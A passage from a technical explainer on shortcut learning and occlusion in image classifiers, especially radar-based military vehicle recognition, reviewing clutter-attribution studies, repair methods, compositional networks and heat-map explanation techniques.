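The network recognised 88% of the BRDM-2 images from the shadow and clutter, but only 3% from the vehicle alone. The ZSU-23-4 shows the opposite pattern. The 97% for the ZIL-131 from shadow and clutter is weaker evidence because, as Belloni and colleagues point out, the network may have defaulted to that label when uncertain. The same caution applies to the overall figure, since the BRDM-2 and ZIL-131 together supplied about three-quarters of the correct labels when the target was hidden.

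Blacked-out regions are also a distribution shift, so some of the errors may come from the black areas themselves.

Mousa Shaya avoided this problem in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* by training a separate network for each test, with the same region blanked out in the training and test images. Removing the central 96 by 96 pixels from each 128-pixel-wide image left only a narrow frame of clutter. A network trained on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network trained on only the central 64 by 64 pixels, which contain the vehicle and a little ground, scored 98.5%.

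These results measure how much information each region contains. They do not show which region an ordinary network uses when given both, which may vary between networks. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), a Fraunhofer conference paper, used heat maps to examine an MSTAR network and concluded that it relied on the target.

### The Shapley value

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much the target, shadow and clutter each contribute to the correct label's score before softmax. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among its contributors.

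The Shapley value of region i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of regions that leaves out i, including the empty set. Here |S| is the number of regions in S, n is the total number of regions (three in this case), and v(S) is the network's score when only the regions in S are visible. Li and colleagues filled the hidden regions with faint random noise.

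The first bracket is a weight. With three regions, it equals 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other regions, and 1/6 when S contains one of them. The second bracket is the amount that region i adds to the score when the network's input already includes S.

Suppose a network gives these scores to an image of a T-72:

| Visible regions | Score for "T-72" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Target | 4 |
| Shadow | 1 |
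| Clutter | 3 |
| Target and shadow | 6 |
| Target and clutter | 9 |
| Shadow and clutter | 5 |
| All three | 12 |

The Shapley value of the clutter is then

φ(clutter) = 1/3 × (3 − 0) + 1/6 × (9 − 4) + 1/6 × (5 − 1) + 1/3 × (12 − 6) = 4.5

The same calculation gives 5.5 for the target and 2 for the shadow. The three values add up to 12, the score for the whole image, so the clutter's share is 4.5/12, or 37.5%. Clutter adds 3 points to an empty image but 6 to one that already shows the target and shadow. A single test would give only 3, by showing the clutter alone, or 6, by hiding it from the full image, whereas the Shapley value averages over all the possibilities.

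### How much the networks used clutter

Li and colleagues applied this method to eight networks trained on MSTAR, listed here from smallest to largest.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clutter | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31.0% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 92.8% |
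| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 95.8% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% | 95.8% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

Clutter contributed between 27% and 50% of the score, and it contributed more than the target did in the four largest networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny had both the highest test accuracy and the highest clutter share, so an engineer choosing a network by its accuracy on MSTAR would have picked the one that depended most on the ground around the vehicle.

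The exact shares would change somewhat if the hidden regions were filled with a different kind of noise, but Peng and colleagues found a similar range, 24% to 44%, in six networks of their own.

### The data and the model

Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the target with that of the clutter:

ratio in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(average target pixel / average clutter pixel)

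A target four times as bright as its surroundings has a target-to-background ratio of 12 decibels. In MSTAR, the typical ratio varies between vehicle types but is nearly the same in the training and test images for each type, so a network can use it as a clue to the label. For the four types with the lowest ratios, the target region lowered A-ConvNet's score for the correct label.

To test this explanation, the researchers brightened or dimmed the clutter to give every image a random ratio within the same narrow range, for example 11 to 14 decibels. An image with a ratio of 18 decibels would need clutter about twice as bright to reach 12. The clutter's share of the score fell, which confirms that the ratio was one of the clues. It did not fall to zero, because the change left the texture of the grass intact. The larger networks especially kept using the clutter.

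The data therefore contain at least two clues, brightness and texture, and the choice of model affects how heavily a network relies on them. All eight networks trained on the same images, but their clutter shares differed by more than 20 points. Li and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more capacity to memorise texture. Their comparison does not isolate size, because the networks also differ in design and the largest ones were pretrained on ordinary photographs. Pretraining probably did not increase the largest networks' reliance on clutter, since it reduced ConvNeXt-Tiny's reliance and raised its test accuracy from 55% to 98%.

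### Repairs tested on unfamiliar clutter

Peng and colleagues used contrastive training, which compares different versions of the same image, to try to make networks ignore the clutter. They kept the target and shadow in each training image and replaced the clutter with either a blank area or random noise. The network had to label both versions correctly, and an extra term in the error penalised it for producing different features for the two.

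They tested the result by pasting vehicles onto real clutter from elsewhere in the MSTAR recordings. The accuracies below for new clutter are the ordinary test accuracies minus the drops they reported.

| Network | Ordinary test, before | Ordinary test, after | New clutter, before | New clutter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 97.9% | 98.0% | 50.3% | 97.1% |
| AM-CNN | 97.7% | 97.6% | 48.8% | 97.1% |
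| MVGGNet | 97.0% | 96.5% | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| ResNet18 | 98.4% | 97.1% | 41.7% | 96.0% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 23.4% | 90.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 33.2% | 94.1% |

The repair restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, with little loss of accuracy on the ordinary test. Some of the gain may have come from training on cut-out vehicles, which had the same kind of artificial edges as those in the test images. The new clutter also came from the same radar, so the test did not cover a new site seen by a new sensor. When the researchers made the clutter 3 decibels stronger relative to the target, the repaired ResNet18, ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2 still lost between 17 and 22 points.

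Cutting out the vehicle and discarding the clutter depends on an accurate outline. With outlines derived from 3D models of the known vehicles, a ResNet18 scored 97.3% and lost nothing when the clutter changed. With outlines drawn by an automatic method, it scored 95.2% and lost 40.9 points when the clutter changed. In practice, choosing the right 3D model requires already knowing what the vehicle is.

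Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, added a second network to weight each feature, with the aim of strengthening features of the vehicle and weakening those of the background. Accuracy on the ordinary MSTAR test rose from 92.8% to 98.6% for the VGG16 network and from 95.7% to 98.2% for ResNet18. The team also tested larger changes of angle and different versions of the T-72, but not unfamiliar backgrounds, so the gains do not show that the networks stopped using the background.

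Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A New Causal Inference Framework for SAR Target Recognition*, used front-door adjustment, a formula from the statistics of cause and effect. It estimates how x affects y through an intermediate step m, even when something unmeasured influences both x and y:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) × Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) × P(x′)

Here x can stand for the image, m for its features and y for the label. The inner sum averages over all the images x′, so the background that happens to appear with one vehicle no longer determines the result. Using MSTAR and a related set of measured and simulated images, the researchers report that several networks recognised vehicles better on unfamiliar backgrounds.

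More recent methods also try to separate the vehicle from its surroundings. In *Dual Contrastive Learning Model Based Background Debiasing in SAR ATR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly recombined targets and backgrounds during training. *Feature Disentanglement Based on Dual-Mask-Guided Slot Attention for SAR ATR Across Backgrounds* (2025) reports a gain of 2% over other advanced methods on MSTAR and a collection of ship images.

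### A test across different places

ATRNet-STAR, the newer collection, allows a harder test. A team at China's National University of Defense Technology used drones to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, a woodland, an open area of sandstone and another of bare soil. The advertised total of 194,324 images includes each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

On a random split of these images, ten networks scored between 76.4% and 96.4%. When they were trained on images from the two open areas and tested on images from the city, factory and woodland, they scored between 12.9% and 33.6%. HDANet, which also learns to outline the vehicle, scored highest on this second test. SARATR-X, a large model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, had the highest score on the random split but scored only 19.5% on the second test.

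Shaya repeated the test with parts of the images blanked out, using a ConvNeXt network. Guessing would score 2.5%.

| Visible part | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing the background raised accuracy in the new places by eight points, so the clutter was causing some of the errors. But the network given only the square around the vehicle still lost 64 points. Some of that loss may come from ground inside the square, because a typical vehicle's box fills only about a third of it. Much of the rest probably comes from changes to the vehicle's own image, which removing clutter would not fix. Buildings and trees can block the radar or add their echoes to the vehicle's.

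Pretraining on radar images did not help here. In Shaya's version of the test, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on the square around the vehicle. When Shaya trained it on MSTAR images with the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2%, six points more than ConvNeXt. SARATR-X is evidently better at extracting information from clutter, but this does not prove that it relies on clutter more when the vehicle is visible.

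### From MSTAR to fielded systems

*On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (Milligan, 2026) concludes that MSTAR is excellent for learning how to build radar classifiers but poor for checking whether they will work in the field. The experiments above support that judgement better than the paper's own comparison does. Milligan reports that a network's accuracy fell from 93% on MSTAR to 41% on ATRNet-STAR, but the ATRNet-STAR results list Soviet military vehicles, and the published dataset contains only civilian ones. Those results also include four vehicle types missing from the MSTAR results, although the paper says both sets came from the same trained network.

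The MSTAR percentages should not be applied to fielded systems, whose training images may cover more sites and more examples of each vehicle. There appear to be no published clutter tests of a radar classifier in military service. ATRNet-STAR has more varied scenes, but its images come from drones flying at 120 to 400 metres, far lower than most military aircraft and satellites.

Fielded systems often compare an image with a library of known vehicles, and Shaya found that gaps in such a library can create a different shortcut. A network trained on all 40 ATRNet-STAR types at a depression angle of 15 degrees identified 22.4% of vehicles correctly at 60 degrees. Shaya then added 60-degree images of 30 of the types to the training data. Accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%, and the network labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30. It seems to have learned that a steep view meant one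 of the vehicles it had seen from that angle. Because the radar's angle is always known, Shaya suggests that software should send an image to an analyst when the library has no image of a possible match from a similar angle.

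## How covering part of an object changes the label

A tree, a wall, a camouflage net or another vehicle can hide part of a target from the camera. Researchers call this occlusion, and the object in front the occluder. Unlike a new background, an occluder replaces some of the target's pixels with its own.

### Lost evidence and false evidence

Covering part of an object can change its label by hiding features that supported the correct label. The covering item's own features may also support a wrong one.

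Suppose a classifier has two labels, bus and bicycle, and three features, which add these points to each label's score:

| Visible part | Points for bus | Points for bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 3 | 0 |
| Body | 2 | 0 |
| Wheels | 1 | 2 |

When the whole bus is visible, the classifier gives the label "bus" a score of 6 and "bicycle" a score of 2, which softmax converts to 98% for bus. If a hedge hides the windows and body, leaving only the wheels visible, the bus score drops to 1 and the bicycle score stays at 2, so the classifier labels the bus a bicycle with 73% confidence.

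The hedge itself added nothing to either score. A metal fence might, if its thin bars look like a bicycle frame. Suppose the fence adds 2 points to bicycle wherever it stands:

| Occluder | Score for bus | Score for bicycle | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | Bus | 98% |
| Hedge over wheels | 5 | 0 | Bus | 99% |
| Hedge over windows | 3 | 2 | Bus | 73% |
| Fence over windows | 3 | 4 | Bicycle | 73% |
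| Hedge over windows and body | 1 | 2 | Bicycle | 73% |
| Fence over windows and body | 1 | 4 | Bicycle | 95% |

The label stays correct when a hedge covers the vehicle's windows but changes when a fence covers them. Hiding the wheels makes the classifier slightly more confident, because they were the only part that resembled a bicycle. The share of an object that is hidden is therefore only a rough guide to how much the classification will suffer.

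A person who sees a hedge in front of a vehicle knows that the hedge may be hiding windows. The classifier in the example only adds up the features it finds, so a hidden window counts the same as a missing one. If the windows alone identify every bus in the training pictures, gradient starvation can make this worse by leaving the weights for the other parts weak.

### Vehicles behind boxes and objects

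*Compositional Convolutional Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2019) opens with a figure of a heavily covered object that an ordinary network labels a bicycle with high certainty. To measure how often such errors occur, the researchers trained VGG-16, an older image network, to recognise 12 kinds of object in photographs where nothing blocked the view. They then tested it on six kinds of vehicle after pasting something over part of each one.

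The occluders were either boxes filled with white, random noise or a texture, or cut-out pictures of objects outside the 12 classes. The researchers also asked five people to label covered pictures.

| Share of vehicle covered | Network, boxes (average) | Network, objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 100% |
| 20–40% | 95.9% | 87.9% | 100% |
| 40–60% | 86.5% | 66.3% | 100% |
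| 60–80% | 46.6% | 42.7% | 98.3% |

The people's scores show that the pictures still contained enough information to identify almost every vehicle. The network simply failed to use it.

When objects hid 40–60% of a vehicle, they lowered the network's score by 20 points more than white boxes that hid the same share. Some of that difference probably comes from false evidence, since an object has recognisable features of its own and a white box has hardly any. But the objects also had irregular outlines, which may disturb a network's features more than straight edges do, so not all 20 points can be attributed to false evidence.

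People did less well in a second test, in which Kortylewski and colleagues covered parts of handwritten digits. With 60–80% of each digit covered, people identified 64% of the digits and the network identified about 19%. A digit has few parts, and hiding the top of a 7 can make it impossible to tell from a 1. Any observer will lose some accuracy when objects are partly covered, so a network's errors are best judged against those of people looking at the same pictures.

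### Objects that change their neighbours' labels

An occluder can also mislead a network about what surrounds it. *Deep Nets: What Have They Ever Done for Vision?* (Yuille and Liu, 2018) describes a photograph of a monkey in a jungle onto which researchers had pasted a guitar. The network labelled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird, probably because people hold guitars far more often than monkeys do, and a colourful shape in a jungle is more often a bird than a guitar. Most of the monkey was still visible, but the guitar acted as misleading context, much as a replaced background does.

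In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested an object detector by pasting an elephant into a picture of a living room and moving it around. In many positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and some books that it had found before, and relabel a chair as a couch.

Such distant effects are possible because each feature in a network's later layers draws on a large area of the picture. An elephant can therefore alter the features at places it does not cover. These striking individual cases are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary pictures. In a military setting, a long pipe tied to a truck's roof might similarly make a classifier more likely to label the truck a rocket launcher.

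### Showing the network covered objects

An obvious remedy is to include covered objects in the training data. In their 2019 paper, Kortylewski and colleagues tested how well this carries over to new kinds of cover. They trained a network on digits with 20–40% of their area hidden, always by occluders on the right half of the picture, then tested it with occluders on either half.

| Occluders in training | Test occluder | Covering the right half | Covering the left half |
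|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds, right half only | White | 97.5% | 76.2% |
| All three kinds, right half only | Noise | 97.4% | 71.7% |
| All three kinds, right half only | Texture | 97.3% | 73.6% |
| White only, right half only | White | 97.1% | 80.8% |
| White only, right half only | Noise | 93.4% | 63.9% |
| White only, right half only | Texture | 93.8% | 67.4% |

The network trained with occluders on the right half performed well when they covered that half, but its accuracy was 16 to 30 points lower when they covered the left. A network trained without any occluders averaged about 70% at this level, so training on the right half had helped only a little on the left. Training with white boxes alone left the network less accurate on both sides when the occluders were noise or textures.

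Occlusion can create gaps in the training data, both in where the cover sits and in what it looks like. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of tanks behind low banks of earth that hide the tracks may recognize tanks with hidden tracks but still fail when a net hangs over the turret.

Adding varied cover to training pictures works better than masking out random squares. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested VGG-16 on photographs of vehicles partly hidden by real objects. Pasting four kinds of artificial occluder onto the training pictures raised its accuracy on the most heavily covered vehicles from 63.0% to 80.8%. CutOut, a simpler and widely used method that masks out random squares, raised it to 75.3%.

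### Networks that ignore hidden parts

The same group also tried changing the network itself so that a hidden part would count as unknown instead of absent. They called the result a compositional network.

The first half of the compositional network is an ordinary image network, which outputs a grid where each position holds the features of one patch of the picture. The compositional network compares these features with a list of patterns that recur in the training pictures. The patterns often correspond to recognisable parts, such as the side of a school bus, an aircraft's tail fin or the top of a bicycle wheel. For each label, the network stores how likely each pattern is at each position, separately for four typical layouts, because a bus looks different from the front and from the side.

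The network also has an occluder model, which it learns from pictures containing none of the objects it has to recognise. This model stores how likely each pattern is in general, regardless of position. At every position the network uses whichever model fits better, the object's or the occluder's:

score(y, m) = Σₚ max(Eₚ, Oₚ)

Here y is the label, m is one of its layouts and p is a position in the grid. Eₚ is the log probability of the features at p if the object is visible there, and Oₚ is their log probability if something else blocks it. Each label's final score is its highest score over the four layouts.

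Return to the bus behind the hedge, with some invented values:

| Position | Bus model | Bicycle model | Occluder model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, behind the hedge | −8 | −6 | −3 |
| Body, behind the hedge | −8 | −6 | −3 |
| Wheels, in view | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Total from object model alone | −17 | −14 | |
| Total using the better fit at each position | −7 | −8 | |

With the object models alone, the label is "bicycle" because leaves often show through a bicycle's frame, so the hedge fits "bicycle" slightly better than "bus". With the occluder model added, both labels get −3 at each hidden position, so the hedge no longer favours either and the wheels decide the label. The wheels fit "bus" better than they did in the first example because the network also uses their position, and these wheels are small and low in the picture.

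The method only stops the hidden regions from misleading the network. If the visible parts look more like a bicycle, the label will still be wrong.

In the first version of the design, an ordinary network labelled every picture, and the compositional model took over only when that network's confidence was below 60%, so it could not correct a confident mistake. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks* that this version classified covered objects well but was poor at locating the occluder unless it was plain white, because it recorded each part only as present or absent. Recording the strength of each match improved both the location and the labels. The 2020 version merged everything into one network.

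### Gains and costs

The table gives results for photographs with real occluders. "Clear" means the training pictures showed uncovered vehicles, and "pasted" means the researchers had added artificial occluders to those pictures. The results for ResNeXt, a stronger image network, come from a longer paper by Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), also called *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*.

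| Network | Training pictures | 0% covered | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Clear | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% |
| VGG-16 | Pasted | 99.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| Compositional VGG-16 | Clear | 99.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| ResNeXt | Clear | 99.5% | 92.9% | 87.6% | 73.9% |
| ResNeXt | Pasted | 99.6% | 94.5% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Compositional ResNeXt | Clear | 99.0% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 91.8% |

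The compositional VGG-16 was trained without partly covered vehicles, but it classified them more accurately than an ordinary VGG-16 trained with them. Most of this advantage disappeared with ResNeXt, the stronger network. The most heavily covered group had only 73 photographs, so the difference between 89.0% and 91.8% is two photographs. An engineer who can paste varied occluders onto the training pictures can get nearly the same accuracy from an ordinary ResNeXt.

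The score of the ordinary network, VGG-16, also depended a lot on how the group trained it. When cut-out objects hid 60–80% of each vehicle, VGG-16 scored 42.7% in the first paper, 47.5% in the second and 62.2% in the third. The best compositional network scored between 87% and 89% each time. The gap shrank from about 45 points to 26, mostly because VGG-16 improved.

The compositional design becomes less attractive as the number of labels grows. The longer 2020 paper used everyday objects from ImageNet to compare it with a ResNeXt trained with CutOut.

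| Labels | Network | 0% covered | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ResNeXt | 98.6% | 69.2% | 40.8% | 20.7% |
| 25 | Compositional | 97.2% | 69.8% | 45.9% | 29.1% |
| 100 | ResNeXt | 97.1% | 53.0% | 25.5% | 10.5% |
| 100 | Compositional | 94.2% | 56.1% | 32.6% | 16.0% |

With 100 labels, the compositional network made twice as many errors as the other network on uncovered objects (5.8% against 2.9%), but was three to seven points more accurate on partly covered ones. Neither network was very useful once half the object was covered.

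The effect of the longer label list is more worrying for target recognition. Both networks were nearly perfect on uncovered objects with either 25 or 100 labels, but with 20–40% of the object hidden, going from 25 labels to 100 lowered ResNeXt's accuracy by 16 points. With more labels, more objects share the parts still in view. A classifier that only has to separate tanks from buses may still work when much of the object is covered, but one that has to name the model of tank may depend on a few small details that a branch can hide.

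A partly covered object gives a detector weaker evidence, so engineers may lower the threshold at which it reports an object. Kortylewski and colleagues point out that this gives the background more influence and produces detections where there is no object, such as an aircraft in an empty patch of sky. They split the score into one part for the object and one for its context, and reduced the weight of the context from 0.5 to 0.2. In their example, this improved the detector's estimate of where a partly hidden aircraft was.

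### How close networks come to people

The vehicle tests made networks look far worse than people. A larger study with newer networks found a much smaller difference.

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, built the IRUO (Image Recognition Under Occlusion) collection from video frames in which real objects blocked the view. It has about 88,000 pictures of 23 classes, many of them animals. They trained each network only on uncovered objects. They also recruited 20 people to label 200 pictures each from a set of 552, and excluded the two who did worst relative to others who labelled the same pictures.

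| Observer | No cover | Up to 50% covered | More than 50% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional network | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

Swin is a transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of a picture directly, and Mixup is a training method that blends pictures. Swin came within three points of people's score at both levels of cover. With 184 pictures at each level, a gap that small could be due to chance.

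People scored much lower on IRUO than in the vehicle test, where they were almost perfect. This may be because IRUO requires finer distinctions, such as between parrot, poultry and other bird. To check whether this had put people at a disadvantage, the researchers merged similar classes and rescored the answers, but the gap between people and Swin hardly changed.

The compositional network came last at every level, which seems to conflict with the earlier papers. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that their pictures were more varied than the earlier vehicle photographs. Including animals may also have hurt the network, because it stores a few fixed layouts for each label, which suits a bus better than a cat that can curl up or stretch. Armoured vehicles are rigid apart from the turret and gun, so the method could do better on them than it did on IRUO, though it would still need to distinguish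 between many similar types.

As cover increased in the full test set, the networks lost accuracy at roughly the same rate, so a network's rank on clear pictures predicted its rank on covered ones well. If that holds more widely, the simplest way to improve how well a classifier handles covered objects is to improve the classifier in general. Swin dates from 2021, and the strongest models of 2026 may well do better. But the researchers warn that they only observed this pattern in the networks they tried and have no theory to explain it.

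### Artificial and real cover

Most occlusion experiments use pasted boxes and objects because they are easy to make and control. Researchers used IRUO to rank 14 combinations of network and training method under real occluders and five artificial kinds, and found very similar rankings.

A plain Vision Transformer was the one large exception, ranking eighth under light real cover but last under all five artificial kinds. An engineer who relied on pasted boxes would have rejected it for a weakness that mattered much less in real scenes.

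With more than half the object hidden, Swin with Mixup scored between 73% and 79% under artificial occluders and 60% under real ones. Some or all of this gap may come from the images rather than the occluders, because the artificial occluders covered pictures that had been easy to classify, while heavily covered objects in real video may also be smaller or more blurred. A test with pasted occluders can still help an engineer choose between networks, but it will probably overestimate accuracy in use.

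### Fences, leaves and nets

Swin did less well against what Kassaw and colleagues call diffuse occlusion, in which the object shows through many small gaps. Their examples are fences and leaves, but the experiment used grey lines and grids drawn over the pictures. Five people and Swin labelled about 250 pictures partly covered by either these patterns or solid grey boxes. At the highest level of cover, people's lead over Swin was about nine points larger for lines and grids than for boxes.

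A second experiment used evenly spaced squares from 1 to 16 pixels wide. Squares of 4 pixels or less impaired Swin's recognition much more than people's, but with 16-pixel squares the difference was small.

The way a transformer divides a picture may explain this. Swin typically starts by cutting the picture into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. If one solid box hides a quarter of the picture, about three-quarters of the patches remain clean, and the network can use those. If single dark pixels hide the same quarter in an even pattern, every patch loses 4 of its 16 pixels and none is clean. People seem to join the visible pieces into one shape without difficulty. The patch explanation is a hypothesis, which the researchers support with maps of a similar transformer's attention.

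A camouflage net or a layer of cut branches hides a vehicle in the same diffuse way, so the result suggests that nets could cause a classifier to mislabel a vehicle that a person can still make out. However, the study did not include nets, and its sample of five people was small.

### Military vehicles

IRUO received funding from a US Army research centre, but it provides little evidence about military vehicles. The researchers removed its boat and vehicle classes because the source videos had very few uncovered examples of either. They kept the separate aeroplane, bicycle and motorcycle classes.

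The Army Research Laboratory has tested detectors on occluded objects in ordinary photographs. Jefferson (2022), in *Baseline Assessment of Object Detection Models on Partially Occluded Objects*, notes that detectors often miss such objects or find them and give them the wrong label. Jefferson compared three detectors by average precision. These are the scores for buses:

| Detector | Uncovered buses | Partly covered buses |
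|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Garcia | 75.3% | 33.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.7% | 52.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 81.9% | 16.1% |

YOLOv5 was the best of the three overall, and much of its sharp drop on covered buses may come from how detections were counted. When Jefferson scored the covered buses, a correct detection of an uncovered bus did not count as correct. If it counted as a false alarm instead, even a perfect detector would score badly. For example, if a detector found all 100 buses in a collection and 20 of them were partly covered, its precision on covered buses would be 20/100, or 20%.

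The YOLOv5 results fit this explanation. For each of the 20 kinds of object in the test, the model's scores for covered and uncovered examples add up to less than 100%, as they would if both were shares of the same total. The Faster R-CNN scores often add up to far more than 100%, so that model's drop from 80% to 52% is probably a better measure of the effect of occlusion.

Yu and Chopra, in *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note from the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, came closer to the military case. They trained a network on pictures of two armoured vehicles, the M2 Bradley and the M1064 mortar carrier. They then altered the appearance of plastic scale models of the vehicles and photographed them with a smartphone, and the network performed worse. Altering a vehicle's appearance is not quite the same as hiding part of it, and photographs of plastic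 models lack the dust, distance and vegetation of a real scene, but the experiment shows that such tests are cheap to run.

Cover could do more harm in overhead images, where a vehicle takes up few pixels. In the vehicle photographs described above, a bus might fill half of a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, so hiding 60% of it would still leave about 10,000 pixels. The tank in the satellite photograph described earlier had about 270 pixels, and hiding 60% of those would leave 108. The percentages in the tables above therefore cannot be applied to satellite images, even when the same share of the vehicle is hidden.

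Drone video can show parts of an object that are hidden in a single photograph. A truck that passes behind a tree is usually in full view a few seconds earlier or later, so software that combines labels from many frames can correct the wrong ones. This helps much less with a parked vehicle under a net, because the net hides the same parts in every frame and the classifier is likely to repeat the same mistake.

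## What heat maps and confidence scores reveal about a decision

When a classifier labels a tank under a net as a bus, an engineer can make a heat map to see which parts of the picture contributed to the label. The confidence score gives the probability the classifier assigned to that label. Both are easy to produce but can mislead.

### What is opaque in a trained network

Engineers with a copy of a trained network won't find the rule it learned in any single weight or small group of weights, even though they can print every weight, run the same picture through twice and check any multiplication by hand.

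The tank classifier with two readings was easy to understand because its inputs had names. A weight of 2.94 on the background and 2.20 on the shape means that the background outweighs the shape. A real network's last layer applies weights to hundreds or thousands of unnamed features. Each feature depends on a long calculation through the earlier layers, and many respond to several unrelated patterns. A large weight between feature 1,107 and "tank" therefore doesn't show whether the network relies on turrets or on sand.

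Dreyer, Berend and colleagues contrast neural networks with aeroplanes in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). Engineers build an aeroplane part by part, so they know what the wings and wheels are for. Training sets all of a network's weights together, and nobody assigns a purpose to any of them.

A network may also have no single rule for recognising an object. For a ship, the wheelhouse may matter most in one photograph and the sails in another, so most explanation methods deal with one picture at a time.

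### How a heat map is made

The simplest heat map is a gradient map. During training, software works out how the error would change if it adjusted each weight slightly. For a gradient map, it leaves the weights alone and works out how a label's score would change if it adjusted each pixel slightly:

importance of pixel i = |∂y_c / ∂xᵢ|

Here y_c is the score of label c before softmax, and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. The map shows which pixels the score is sensitive to, and these may not be the pixels that produced it. For example, in a network trained to play the video game Breakout, the gradient was stronger around the ball than on it, because moving the ball there would have changed the score most.

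Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in a paper of that name, works on features instead of pixels. It uses the last convolutional layer, where each feature still has a position in the picture. The software first averages the gradient of the label's score over all Z positions of feature k:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

A_k(i, j) is the strength of feature k at position (i, j), and α_k is the feature's importance to the label. The software then adds up the features at each position, weighted by importance, and sets negative totals to zero:

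L(i, j) = max[0, Σ_k α_k × A_k(i, j)]

Suppose a picture has four positions and three features. For the label "tank", the importance is 0.5 for tracks, 0.75 for sand and −1 for windows.

| Position | Tracks | Sand | Windows | Weighted total | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

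The brightest position on the heat map contains only sand, so an engineer would suspect a shortcut. The map leaves out the windows at the bottom right, although they are evidence against "tank".

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions, so each one corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. The tank in the satellite photograph, at 23 by 12 pixels, would cover about one or two blocks, so a bright spot there could come from the turret or from the sand beside it.

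An accurate heat map should mark whatever the network relied on, even if that was the background. Researchers sometimes judge maps by whether they mark the object, which is therefore a poor test of an explanation. For example, when Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of each Grad-CAM map, 56.5% of their results on ImageNet were wrong, including the 30.4% in which the network had chosen the wrong label.

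### The horse and the photographer's tag

The best-known success of heat maps involves photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that combines hand-designed measurements of local patterns with a simple linear classifier. Their average precision on horses was similar, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

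The researchers made heat maps by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the label's score and divides it among the units that contributed to it, then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The pixels' shares add up to the original score:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

The network's heat maps were brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's were often brightest in the lower left corner, where some photographs had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and people had used the collection for years without noticing the pattern.

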